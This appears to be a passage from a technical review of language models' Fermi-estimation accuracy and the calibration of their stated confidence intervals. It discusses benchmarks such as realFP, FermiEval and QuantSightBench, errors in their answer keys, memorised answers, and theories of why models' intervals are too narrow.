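This no longer works for 99% intervals, because covering all the other 97 estimates gives only 97% coverage, so the intervals have to cover slips too. If slips make answers too high as often as too low, covering one direction gives at most 98.5%, so each interval has to extend by a factor of about 1,000 both ways. A model that could estimate its slip rate at 3%, but couldn't identify which answers contained slips, would have to give 99% intervals six orders of magnitude wide, even though its answers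 are within a factor of 5 about two thirds of the time. Finding the three slips would be much more useful, and a later section covers whether checks of units and plausibility can do that.

Slips barely change the average error either. In this example, the three slips raise the mean log error from 0.54 to 0.61. Detecting them requires knowing the share of answers that are wrong by one, two, or more orders of magnitude.

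### The benchmark of 2021

Kalyan and colleagues introduced Fermi questions as a test for language models. Their realFP dataset contains 928 real questions from websites, quizzes and olympiads. Each question comes with supporting facts and a short program that calculates the answer from them. For "How many litres of water does a school use each week?", the facts are that a week has 7 days, a student uses 18 litres a day and a school has 516 students. The program multiplies these numbers to get 65,016 litres.

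Because 928 questions are not many to train on, they also generated 10,000 synthetic ones from 12 templates and a database of about 500 objects. A typical template is "How many X fit in Y?", and its program divides the volume of Y by the volume of X.

They then trained T5, a language model from Google, on these questions and tested it on realFP in three ways. The scores use the graded scale from the previous section, on which an answer loses a third of a point for each order of magnitude:

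- Given exactly the facts it needed, T5 scored 0.36 at best.
- When irrelevant facts brought the list up to 20, the best score fell to 0.23.
- With only the question, it scored 0.21 if it answered directly and 0.04 if it wrote a program.

A much simpler network that converted the question directly into a number scored 0.32. If every error above three orders of magnitude counts as three, this score means an average error of 2.0 orders, and T5's 0.21 means 2.4. The paper's summary, that models were off by two orders on average, is therefore about right as a lower limit. T5 was still off by 1.9 orders when it was given all the right numbers, so missing facts explain only part of its error.

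### How far off newer models are

Scores on realFP have roughly tripled since then. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, measured 0.42 for GPT-3.5, 0.47 for Llama 3 and 0.50 for GPT-4, each with its best prompt. Part of the difficulty came from how the questions were worded. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on questions it had classified as clear and concise, and 0.35 on the others.

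Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.61 for an unnamed frontier model. The median score was 0.74, which corresponds to being off by a factor of 6. The model did best on questions with answers between 1 and 1,000 (0.67) and worst on those with answers below 1 (0.39).

The number of steps made almost no difference to the score. The model scored 0.608 when the reference solution had at most two steps and 0.602 when it had five or more. If each step added an independent error of a factor of 2, the score should drop by about 0.07 between two steps and five. The long group had 49 questions, so chance could hide a drop of that size. It may also be that one bad factor usually causes most of the error, as in the concrete example.

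*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* is the most detailed source on the share of answers that are badly wrong. It tested 15 models whose parameters anyone can download on 529 questions from realFP. This table includes five of those models.

| Model | Median log error | Off by more than 10× | Off by more than 100× | Off by more than 10^8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
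| gpt-oss-20b | 0.95 | 47.5% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.07 | 52.3% | 33.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.17 | 54.7% | 36.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.39 | 59.6% | 40.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.88 | 78.1% | 62.8% | 13.2% |

Even gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate of the 15 models, missed by more than a factor of 100 on almost a third of the questions. Oddly, the last column hardly changes among the four better models. This may be largely because 43 of the questions (8%) have answers above 10^15 or below 10^−15.

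The table probably understates the models' ability. The researchers switched off the models' thinking modes and used prompts that required the answer before the reasoning. The researchers did not test frontier or reasoning models.

They also tried the opposite order with a group of five models, which had to list their factors and leave the multiplication to a calculator. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%, when it should have fallen if arithmetic slips had been the main problem. The paper's explanation is that the models chose the wrong factors, and that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong intuition. This is what the formula for combining errors would predict.

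Adding a list of reference values made the answers even worse. As printed in the paper's appendix, the list gives the Earth's radius as 6.371 km, which is too small by a factor of 1,000. People make such mistakes too, though this one can't have mattered for most of the questions.

All 15 models also overestimated quantities below 10^6 and underestimated those above 10^9. For gpt-oss-20b, the fitted trend implies that a typical answer is about 30 times too low when the true value is 10^12. Some of this pattern may come from errors in the reference answers, since a reference that is too high makes a correct answer look too low. But if models also overestimate small factors and underestimate large ones, the errors in a product of several large factors would be in the same direction, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

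Random errors should differ from one attempt to the next, so averaging many attempts should remove most of them. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing LLM World Models* that the median of repeated answers was more accurate than single answers on questions such as how many marbles fit in a cup. On realFP, however, combining 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by only 1.7% for the median model, so most of the error there repeats across attempts.

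The results look much better in *Beyond Guesswork* (Abate, 2025), a blog post by the data company TextQL. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 158 Science Olympiad questions and allowed it to reason at length. With the basic prompt, 94 answers had the right power of ten, 54 were off by one power of ten, six by two and four by three or more. GPT-4o had 91 right answers and 19 that were off by two or more.

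According to the post, the company's own AI agent wrote it and did the statistics, so it deserves some caution. The example in the basic prompt also wrongly rounded 25,000 to 10^5, when the nearest power of ten is 10^4. This might have caused some of the 54 near misses, but a different prompt without the example still produced 49. In the post, 6% of answers were off by two or more orders of magnitude, compared with over 30% in the table, and that gap is too large for rounding to explain. Different models, different questions and the chance to reason first could all contribute.

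### Answer keys in whole powers of ten

In the Fermi event at Science Olympiad, an American competition for school students, teams of two have 50 minutes and no calculator. Under the rules in Science Olympiad's *Fermi Questions* (2024), they write each answer as only the exponent of a power of ten. They earn five points for the right exponent, three if they miss by one and one if they miss by two. FermiEval, the interval benchmark from the previous section, takes its 1,000 questions from a public collection of these tests.

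The rules round the leading digit at 5, so 4.99 × 10^6 has the exponent 6, and 5.001 × 10^3 has the exponent 4. A key of 8 stands for anything from 5 × 10^7 to just under 5 × 10^8. This range is not centred on 10^8 on a log scale, where the halfway point between 1 and 10 is about 3.16 rather than 5. If the true answers are spread evenly on that scale, they lie on average 0.2 orders of magnitude above the key, and perfect estimates would look slightly too high.

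Under this rule the key for 80,000 is 5, not the 4 that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* assumes.

### Wrong keys

People make the keys by hand, and Abrams spends 30 to 60 hours on each exam. His fish example still contains a doubtful step. He gets 1,000 m³ per fish by assuming that fish are 20 metres apart, but a cube with 20-metre sides holds 8,000 m³. With that figure, the answer is 4.4 × 10^11 and the key changes from 12 to 11.

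*LLMs are Overconfident*, the paper behind FermiEval, prints four sample questions, and the answer key for one of them is wrong. The question asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The state's area is about 1.2 × 10^11 m², and each penny takes up a square of about 3.6 × 10^−4 m², so the answer is about 3 × 10^14. The key gives the exponent as 13 instead of 14. A model that calculated correctly could reasonably be 99% sure of 14 and give an interval containing only that value. The interval score would penalise it by 200 points.

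realFP has similar problems. Liu and colleagues dropped two test questions because the reference answers were inaccurate, and Sentinel warns its reviewers that a low score may mean a faulty reference answer. In *fermi*, the programmer sonofhypnos looked into GPT-4's low scores on a small sample and found two confused reference answers, one question with no clear unit, and two cases where GPT-4's estimate was better than the reference.

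The largest audit is in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, which flagged questions where the 15 models broadly agreed with each other but differed from the answer key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. It flagged 29 of the 529 questions, or 5.5%. Four of these had a value that the researchers could check independently, and the models were right each time. Most of the others were badly posed. The 5.5% is only a rough figure, because the method can't find wrong keys on questions where the models disagree, and it could flag a correct key when the models share a mistake.

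Errors at this rate put a ceiling on the coverage that anyone can measure. If a share k of the keys is wrong by enough to fall outside an honest interval, then:

highest measurable coverage = stated probability × (1 − k)

With k = 5.5%, a perfectly calibrated model's 90% intervals would appear to cover 85% of the keys, and its 99% intervals 93.6%. Both lose about five percentage points, but the loss matters much more at the 99% level, where the apparent miss rate rises more than sixfold, from 1% to 6.4%. To cover 99% of the keys, the model would have to widen its intervals to allow for errors in the keys.

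Wrong answer keys can't explain all of the misses, though. On FermiEval, models' 99% intervals contained the keyed answer only about 65% of the time, far below any plausible ceiling set by errors in the key. That ceiling will matter more as models improve, because it limits how well a benchmark can distinguish a model whose intervals contain the true answer 95% of the time from one whose intervals contain it 99% of the time.

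### Memorised answers

Another weakness of public questions with public answers is that a model may have seen them in training. A student built the collection behind FermiEval to practise for the competition and put it online in May 2023 (landy8697 (2023), in *Fermi Questions Practice Website*). The realFP questions have been available since 2021. The most famous Fermi question, the number of piano tuners in Chicago, appears with a worked solution in Nous Research's *Fermi Estimation*, part of a public collection of reasoning tasks.

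A model that remembers an answer doesn't have to estimate it. Suppose a model recalls 30% of a benchmark's answers exactly and has an average log error of 1 on the rest. Its average error on the benchmark would be 0.7, but the user should expect an error of 1 on a new question. Memory also distorts tests of intervals. The model could give very narrow, correct intervals for the answers it remembers, which would raise its coverage without showing that it can judge the error of a real estimate. They would also improve the correlation between interval width and error, since the remembered answers would have both narrow intervals and zero error.

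It is unclear how much of this has happened. The open models in the table miss half the realFP answers by more than a factor of ten, so they can't have memorised most of them. On the 29 flagged questions, they also agreed on answers that differed from the key, so they were not reciting it. It is harder to tell whether memorisation explains the better results on the Science Olympiad questions.

Errors in an answer key could help show whether a model has seen it. A model that works out the pennies question correctly should get 14, but the key gives 13, so a model that answers 13 has either made a mistake or seen the key. A model that reproduced many such errors would almost certainly have seen it.

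New questions avoid the problem, but good ones are hard to write because models have already learned so much. Renda and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason so few benchmarks test reasoning under uncertainty. Templates like those of Kalyan and colleagues can produce combinations that nobody has asked about. Chuang and colleagues also included questions about future events, whose answers can't be in the training data of a model trained before those events.

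## How often stated intervals contain the true value

*LLMs are Overconfident* reports that the models' 99% intervals contained the true value 65% of the time. They missed it on about 175 of FermiEval's 500 test questions, when about five misses would be expected.

### What FermiEval asked for

The researchers prompt the model for two whole numbers, L and U, that define an interval from 10^L to 10^U. For example, L = 5 and U = 7 means "between 100,000 and 10 million". A model that assigns at least 99% probability to a single power of ten may give the same number twice. The model can reason briefly before answering, but its whole response must stay under 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers repeat the test at stated probabilities of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%.

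The study tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. Which version is unclear, because Grok-3-mini appears in the text but Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning turned off, appears in the table of scores. All three are small, cheap models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Three open models, the largest of them Qwen2.5-32B, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

The paper gives exact coverage only for GPT-4o mini:

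| Stated probability | Coverage | Misses out of 500 | Misses if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 185 | 50 |
| 95% | 59% | 205 | 25 |
| 99% | 64% | 180 | 5 |

With 500 questions, each coverage figure could vary by about two percentage points by chance, so the dip at 95% may be noise. But coverage should have risen by nine points between the 90% and 99% intervals, and it rose by only one, so asking for 99% was little safer than asking for 90%.

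### How far outside the intervals the answers fell

Coverage treats a miss by a factor of ten the same as a miss by a factor of a billion. *LLMs are Overconfident* doesn't report the size of the misses, but its interval scores limit how large they can be on average. At the 99% level, each order of magnitude between the true value and the interval adds 200 points to the score, and GPT-4o mini's average score was 237.57. If the whole score came from misses and none from interval width, the average distance would be 237.57 / 200 = 1.19 orders of magnitude per question. The 64% of questions that its intervals covered contribute nothing to this distance, so the misses average at most 1.19 / 0.36 = 3.3 orders of magnitude beyond the nearest bound, a factor of about 2,000. Interval width hardly changes this limit, which would be 3.26 if the intervals were three orders of magnitude wide on average.

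Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok both scored about 320 at the same confidence level. If their coverage was also near 65%, the intervals that missed the true value were off by about 4.6 orders of magnitude on average.

A few extreme questions may account for these averages, since the benchmark allows answers anywhere from 10^−100 to 10^100. GPT-4o mini's 180 misses add up to at most 594 orders of magnitude. If five of them were off by 80 orders each, the other 175 would average only about 1.1 orders, close to the minimum of one, because all the bounds and answers are whole exponents. The scores are therefore compatible with either many large misses or a few enormous ones and many near misses.

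Results for other models make the second possibility less likely. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested its 15 open models on the same 500 questions but asked for single estimates instead of intervals. Depending on the model, between 17% and 54% of the estimates were off by more than a factor of 100, so large errors were common on these questions, at least for models of that size.

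### Asking for more confidence

Bahaj and colleagues tested the effect of the stated probability more thoroughly, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They used five probability levels from 60% to 95% and asked each question five times at each level. The three sets of questions, all with numerical answers, were 1,606 from MMLU (a broad collection of exam questions), 2,058 from two collections of medical questions, and 3,262 from FinQA (questions about companies' financial reports).

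The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o mini's intervals that contained the right answer.

| Questions | 60% stated | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 67 |
| MMLU, reasoning step by step | 81 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 80 |
| Medical | 60 | 60 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| FinQA | 17 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 21 |

The values barely change across each row. Only FinQA rises visibly, by four points when it should have risen by 35. GPT-3.5 Turbo's values varied just as little, staying between 59% and 60% on MMLU and between 47% and 49% on the medical questions.

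If a model's intervals contain the answer about equally often at every confidence level, the model can look well calibrated when a researcher tests only the level that matches that rate. On the medical questions, GPT-4o mini's 60% intervals contained the answer almost exactly 60% of the time. On MMLU with step-by-step reasoning, its intervals contained the answer about equally often at each level, so they were too wide for 60%, about right for 80% and too narrow for 95%. These intervals were therefore overprecise only at the higher levels.

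Bahaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the stated level and the length of the interval, and it was never further from zero than 0.012. This sounds like the more direct test, but it is much weaker evidence than the hit rates. The lengths are in the raw units of each question, and the answers in MMLU go up to almost 10 trillion. Suppose a model doubled the length of every interval when the stated level rose from 60% to 95%, and that one of the 1,606 questions had an interval far longer than all the others combined. The correlation over these two levels would be:

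correlation ≈ 1 / √(10 × 1,606) = 0.008

A model that responded strongly to every request could still get a correlation near zero, because the differences between questions are much larger than the differences between levels.

The hit rates don't have this problem, since each question counts once whatever its units. They show that any widening of the intervals was far too small to reach the confidence level the prompt asked for. They don't rule out some widening, though, because doubling an interval won't turn a miss into a hit if the model is off by a factor of 2,000.

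The prompt may have contributed to the flat coverage. In the version printed in the appendix, the lower bound must be low enough that the answer has only a "(100 − c/2)%" probability of being below it, where c is the stated level. For a 95% interval, this gives 52.5% instead of 2.5%. The prompt then correctly requires 95% confidence that the answer lies between the bounds. If the real prompt contained the mistake, not just the printed one, the models received contradictory instructions. But GPT-4o mini's coverage was also flat in FermiEval, whose prompt doesn't contain this mistake.

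### The missing financial reports

The hit rate on FinQA, below 25%, is so low that it needs a separate explanation. FinQA's questions refer to particular financial reports, but the prompt parts that Bahaj and colleagues list (instructions, confidence level, answer format and question) don't include a report. If the models did work without the reports, many of the questions were unanswerable, such as those asking how much revenue grew between two years without naming the company.

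Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They added a hint to the prompt, an interval generated around the right answer. GPT-4o mini's average hit rate on FinQA rose from 18% to between 45% and 50%, depending on the wording. On MMLU, where the question usually contains everything the model needs, the average was 68% without the hints and between 64% and 69% with them.

FinQA therefore shows little about how well these models reason about finance, but it does test their intervals. A calibrated model could cover 95% of the answers without seeing the reports, by giving intervals wide enough to include almost any plausible growth rate or ratio. GPT-4o mini's intervals were wider on FinQA than on the other questions, relative to the size of their bounds (see the next section), but still far too narrow.

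### The perception tunnel

*LLMs are Overconfident* proposes a theory of why coverage stops rising. It assumes that the model has inferred a full probability distribution F for the answer, but uses only a slice of it each time somebody asks. The paper calls this a *perception tunnel*. It works like this:

1. The slice holds a share β of the total probability. Its position is random, so it may cover the lower part of F on one query and the upper part on the next.
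2. The model treats the slice as if it were the whole distribution. For a 90% interval, it cuts 5% of the slice off each end.
3. The interval therefore holds 90% of the slice, which is 0.9 × β of the full distribution.

If F itself is accurate, this gives a simple prediction:

coverage = stated probability × β

As the stated probability approaches 100%, coverage approaches β. GPT-4o mini's 64% coverage at the 99% level suggests a β of about 0.65. With that value, the theory predicts coverage of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% at the three levels, and the measured values were 63%, 59% and 64%. The first prediction is too low by about twice the margin expected from chance, and the other two are close. But constant coverage of 62% at all three levels would fit these numbers slightly better, so they give no particular reason to believe in the tunnel.

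Lower confidence levels test the theory harder, because it predicts that coverage falls steeply there. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini's 95% intervals covered 67% of the answers, which implies a β of 0.71. Its 60% intervals should then cover only 42%, but they covered 69%. No value of β can produce this result, because β is at most 1 and the theory therefore limits coverage to the stated probability. To explain it, the theory would need the added assumption that the model also ignores the stated level, or that its full distribution F is too wide.

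An appendix to the paper describes a more concrete mechanism. A model that reasons before answering follows one line of reasoning, and its interval reflects only the uncertainty that remains after that. In the ocean fish example, a model that assumes most fish live in the top 10 metres would give an interval ten times lower than a model that assumes the top 100 metres, and neither interval would include the uncertainty about which depth is right. The appendix predicts that overconfidence gets worse when a model generates text with less randomness, but reports no measurements of this.

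### Pooling many intervals

If the tunnel theory is right, the intervals can be corrected by asking the same question many times and collecting the lower and upper bounds. The corrected 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile of the lower bounds to the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. The paper proves that these converge on the correct bounds of F, whatever β is.

Here is the proof for β = 0.65. The slice can start anywhere between the 0th and the 35th percentile of F. The lower bound of a 90% interval cuts off 5% of the slice, or 3.25 percentage points, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between the 3.25th and the 38.25th percentile of F. The 5th percentile of the lower bounds is 5% of the way along this range, at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5. This is the 5th percentile of F, where the lower bound of a 90% interval should be. The same argument works for the upper bound.

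The paper doesn't test this on a real model. Doing so for a 99% interval would take at least a few hundred answers to each question, because it requires finding the lowest 0.5% of the lower bounds.

Bahaj and colleagues did something similar on a small scale before the tunnel theory existed. They combined three of GPT-4o mini's intervals for the same question into one that ran from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. Under the tunnel theory, the lowest and highest starting points of three random slices are on average (1 − β)/2 apart, so combining the intervals should raise coverage by that amount. The table compares this prediction with the result at the 95% level, using the β implied by the coverage of the single intervals.

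| Questions | One interval | Three combined | Three combined, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67% | 76% | 82% |
| Medical | 60% | 71% | 79% |
| FinQA | 21% | 36% | 60% |

Combining intervals helped, but the gain was only about 60% of what was predicted on MMLU and the medical questions, and less than 40% on FinQA. The intervals apparently vary less from one query to the next than the theory requires. Pooling a few hundred of them would probably still improve coverage, but is unlikely to reach the full 95%.

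When the researchers combined nine intervals from a mixture of confidence levels, coverage reached 85% on MMLU, 82% on the medical questions and 55% on FinQA. Adding another interval can only make the combined one wider, so coverage would keep rising even if the extra intervals were nonsense. The paper doesn't measure the width of the combined intervals, so we can't tell whether they were more informative or only wider. Averaging the bounds, which doesn't widen the interval in this way, brought no clear gain on any of the three sets.

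*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that averaging 30 answers barely reduced the error on the FermiEval test questions, as on realFP, because about 89% of the variance in a typical open model's errors was common to all its answers to the same question. This is compatible with the tunnel theory, under which about 94% of the error variance should be common to all answers if F is a normal distribution, β is 0.65 and the model answers with the middle of its slice. Pooling bounds can still work when the central estimate barely improves, because its purpose is to find out how wide the interval should be.

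### People do it too

Psychologists found the same two problems in people long before anyone tested a language model. People's 90% intervals contain the right answer only about half the time and, like GPT-4o mini's, their width hardly changes with the stated confidence level. In one comparison, people's 99% and 75% intervals did not differ significantly in width.

When researchers asked people for ten 90% intervals and then asked how many of the ten contained the true value, the average guess was six. People who believed in their 90% intervals would have answered nine. This is evidence against the usual interpretation that people are too sure of what they know.

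Coverage also depends on how the question is asked. A researcher can ask directly for an 80% interval, or ask separately for a number that the answer has a 90% chance of exceeding and a number that it has a 90% chance of falling below. The two methods should give the same interval, but in an experiment that compared them, the direct question produced 39% coverage and the separate questions produced 57%.

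Another explanation of these findings does not assume that people are so overconfident. In everyday life, a range is useful only if it is fairly narrow. A plumber who says a job will take two to three hours is quite often wrong, but the customer can plan the afternoon. A range of ten minutes to four days would almost always be right but would help nobody. Under this explanation, people asked for a 90% interval give the sort of range they would normally give, sacrificing some accuracy to be informative, and the unfamiliar percentage makes little difference. When they are asked how many of their ranges are right, a low number is as informative as a high one, so they answer more honestly.

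The same could be true of language models, which learn from text full of such everyday ranges. Bahaj and colleagues' results fit this explanation better than the tunnel theory, because a single all-purpose range would be too wide for a 60% interval and too narrow for a 95% one. GPT-4o mini's stated intervals may also leave out uncertainty that the model computes. When *LLMs are Overconfident* built intervals from the model's token probabilities, a method explained in a later section, coverage rose to between 85% and 90%.

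Two experiments would help separate the explanations. One is to ask a model what share of its 99% intervals it expects to contain the true value. If it has no access to the tails of its distribution, it should answer about 99%, but if it is trying to be informative, it should give a lower number, as people do. The other is to tell the model how the interval score works. A model that narrows its intervals to be helpful would then have a reason to widen them.

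### Newer models

Intervals from more capable models still contain the true value much less often than they should. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals on 400 questions about population statistics, such as smoking rates, personality traits and salaries. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

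This is lower than the 65% on FermiEval, but it doesn't mean newer models have become worse. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23%, which is a log error of roughly 0.1. On FermiEval, rounding would usually hide an error of that size. Here it was enough to put the true value outside most of the intervals, because the model's estimates were fairly good but its intervals were much too narrow.

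Larger models had higher coverage. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43%, compared with just under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, whose median error was about 90%. More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but Hobor and colleagues found no significant change in coverage.

Some of the questions were also vague. One asks what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without saying where "extremely high" begins. A sensible interval would have to allow for different cut-offs as well as for uncertainty about how conscientious Germans are. Some models asked for clarification. The researchers counted these responses as invalid and left them out of the coverage figures.

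Asking for a distribution avoids one of the earlier difficulties, because a 95% interval calculated from a mean and a standard deviation is always wider than the 90% interval. Both can still be too narrow. Renda and colleagues asked six models for distributions and found the distributions worth only about as much as five data points. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (2026), models estimated regression coefficients, which describe how strongly factors such as age or blood pressure predict an outcome. Across four datasets, a Claude model's 95% intervals contained 25 of 34 coefficients, and its 90% intervals contained 23.

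Coverage varied widely between subjects. Claude's 95% intervals contained all ten coefficients in a diabetes dataset but only four of ten in a breast cancer dataset. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's intervals contained nine and one, respectively. Ten coefficients is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Coverage in one subject is therefore a poor guide to coverage in another.

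The newest models with published results took a different kind of test, in which they could write and run code and so calculated their intervals instead of judging them from memory. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, invented stories with tables of data. In some tasks, the models had to estimate how strongly one thing in the story affects another and give a 95% interval. Of the 2,231 intervals, 39% contained the true value. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 46%.

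Most of these failures probably have a different cause from those on FermiEval. Coverage was 79% when the data were clean, but fell to 29% when the tables contained very noisy measurements in place of important variables. The models nearly always used standard statistical methods for the interval, such as recalculating the estimate on many random resamples of the data. These methods show how much the estimate would vary with a different sample, but they don't by themselves reveal that noise has biased it. Similarly, the close agreement among the 510 cheese sandwich answers didn't reveal that all of them were wrong.

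In one task, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The interval would have had to be 3.4 times as wide to include the true effect. All eight leading models missed it in all three attempts.

Another task shows a mechanism similar to the one in the FermiEval appendix. The true effect was 0.42, but the estimate depended heavily on which method the model used to adjust the data. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on three attempts. Each interval assumed the chosen method was correct, so none of them accounted for the disagreement between methods.

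Leban and colleagues class 72% of the misses as intervals that were in roughly the right place but too narrow. The median interval in this group needed to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true value. But their test for "the right place" is lenient when effects are small, because it divides the error by one plus a measure of the effect's size. The estimate of −0.017, for example, is a seventh of the true value, but its relative error under this test is 9%. So some of the intervals classed as too narrow belong to estimates that were badly wrong.

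## Whether intervals are wider when errors are larger

Intervals that are too narrow on average, like most of those in the previous section, can still be useful if they are widest where the errors are largest.

### A thousand questions from the news

Qin and Andriushchenko look for this property in QuantSightBench. An automated pipeline turned news articles into the benchmark's 1,000 numerical questions, whose answers were due between September 2025 and January 2026. The 11 models had learned only from earlier text. About a quarter of the questions concern business, finance and technology, and the rest range from politics to sport. Each model gave 90% intervals in three settings:

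- *Zero-shot*: the model sees only the question.
- *Background*: it also gets a short description of the situation.
- *Agentic*: it can search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles, as often as it likes, before answering.

This table shows coverage in the agentic setting for eight of the models.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
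| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, chance could move each figure by up to three points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. But even the best model missed about 209 times, when a calibrated model would have missed 100.

The misses were much smaller than on FermiEval. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average interval score of 7.00, so its misses were on average at most 1.3 log units beyond the nearest bound. That is a factor of 4 if the paper uses natural logarithms and 21 if it uses base 10. The corresponding limit for GPT-4o mini on FermiEval was a factor of about 2,000.

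Search helped the weaker open models most and may have hurt some of the stronger models. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 76% to 78% of the answers when it had only the background text, depending on how much it reasoned, but 74.6% when it could search.

Some of the questions can be answered without forecasting, although the pipeline was supposed to remove those that a model could answer by recall. One of the paper's three examples asks for the yearly sum that rich countries have agreed to provide for climate finance by 2035. They agreed on 300 billion dollars in November 2024. Another asks for the death toll of the Air India crash of June 2025, which officials had put at 260 by July. A model that can recall or look up such a number can give a very narrow interval and be exactly right. This is a useful skill, but it only requires distinguishing a known fact from an estimate, not a good estimate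 from a bad one.

### Large answers and long searches

Coverage falls as the true answer gets larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half of these. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale.

Grouping questions by their true answer is slightly unfair, because the model doesn't know the answer when it chooses the interval. Even perfect forecasts look bad in the groups with extreme answers. The ideal forecaster from the first section knows the day's weather situation, and its 90% intervals are always the right width. Yet its intervals contain the outcome on 98% of the days when the outcome is 0 and on only 58% of the days when it is 3, because an outcome that extreme is usually far from what the forecaster expected that day.

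This effect should be small in QuantSightBench, whose answers span many orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude for the answers and 0.3 for a calibrated model's errors, coverage would drop by only 1.5 points for answers 10,000 times larger than the typical one. Most of the observed drop is therefore probably real. Grouping questions by the model's own central estimate would show whether it is.

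A few mistakes could account for the worst scores on large answers. Gemini 3 Pro's average interval score was 23.7 for answers above 100,000. In natural logarithms, an interval that misses by a factor of a million adds 276 points to the score for that question, so misses of this size on 6% of the questions would add about 17 points to the average. A model could easily be off by that factor if it answered in millions when the answer should have been in single units.

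Coverage also falls with the number of searches, from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times. The paper points out that models search more when a question is hard, so the searches themselves probably didn't lower coverage. But a model has access to the number of searches it made when it writes the interval. It could have widened the interval after many unsuccessful searches, and on average it didn't widen it enough.

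If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval with 86% coverage extends 1.48 standard deviations each way, and one with 65% coverage extends 0.93. Relative to the errors, the intervals after five searches were therefore 63% as wide as those after one. The typical error could have tripled while the width grew by a factor of 1.9, or grown by 58% while the width stayed the same, so the drop in coverage doesn't show whether the models widened their intervals. The figures also pool all 11 models, and some of the drop could come from less accurate models searching more often.

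### Reasoning effort and a named confidence level

More reasoning raised coverage for three of the four models tested at different effort levels. All four had background text but no search. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1 | – | 65.0 |

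Only the seven-point gain for Claude Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would explain. Its interval score also improved, from 7.45 to 6.74, so the gain in coverage didn't come just from widening the intervals.

Hobor and colleagues found nothing like this on population statistics, where more effort widened the intervals but the absolute errors showed no trend (rank correlation with effort of −0.013). Perhaps reasoning helps more when the prompt contains something to reason about. Either way, a wider interval does not necessarily signal a larger error, since the models' interval widths changed here without any change in their errors.

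GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave wider intervals when asked for 95% confidence than for 80%, whereas GPT-4o mini hardly adjusted its intervals to the confidence level requested. The newer models still didn't widen their intervals enough, and the shortfall in coverage was larger at the higher levels.

Intervals also contained the answer more often when the prompt named a confidence level. Without one, GPT-5.4's intervals contained the answer 68% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6's 67%. Asking for 90% confidence raised these figures to 75% and 74%. This fits the previous section's idea that models start from an everyday range, and suggests that they then adjust it too little. Average interval scores improved as well, from 11.44 to 7.32 for GPT-5.4, though this comparison is a bit harsh because it scores the original ranges as 90% intervals when the prompt hadn't asked for 90%.

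### The problem with midpoints

Qin and Andriushchenko also plot the relative width of each model's intervals against its mean relative error. Width tends to rise with error for all the models, though the trend is much stronger for some than for others. They take this as evidence that models have some awareness of how hard a question is.

Their measures use the middle of the interval as the model's estimate and divide both the width and the error by the true value. This would produce an upward trend even if the model did not know how large its errors were. Suppose the true value is 10, the model's median is also 10, and its interval runs from 1 to 100. The midpoint is 50.5, so the recorded error is 405%, although the median is exactly right.

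The midpoint is so far off because the interval is symmetric around the median on the log scale, as it should be for a quantity that might be ten times larger or smaller. On the ordinary scale, nearly all of the interval lies above the median. The next table shows an example in which a model's median is exactly right on four questions and each interval runs from the median divided by k to the median times k.

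| k | Relative width | Recorded error at the midpoint | Log error at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 150% | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 990% | 405% | 0 |
| 100 | 9,999% | 4,901% | 0 |

The width–error correlation for these four questions is a perfect 1, and the model made no errors.

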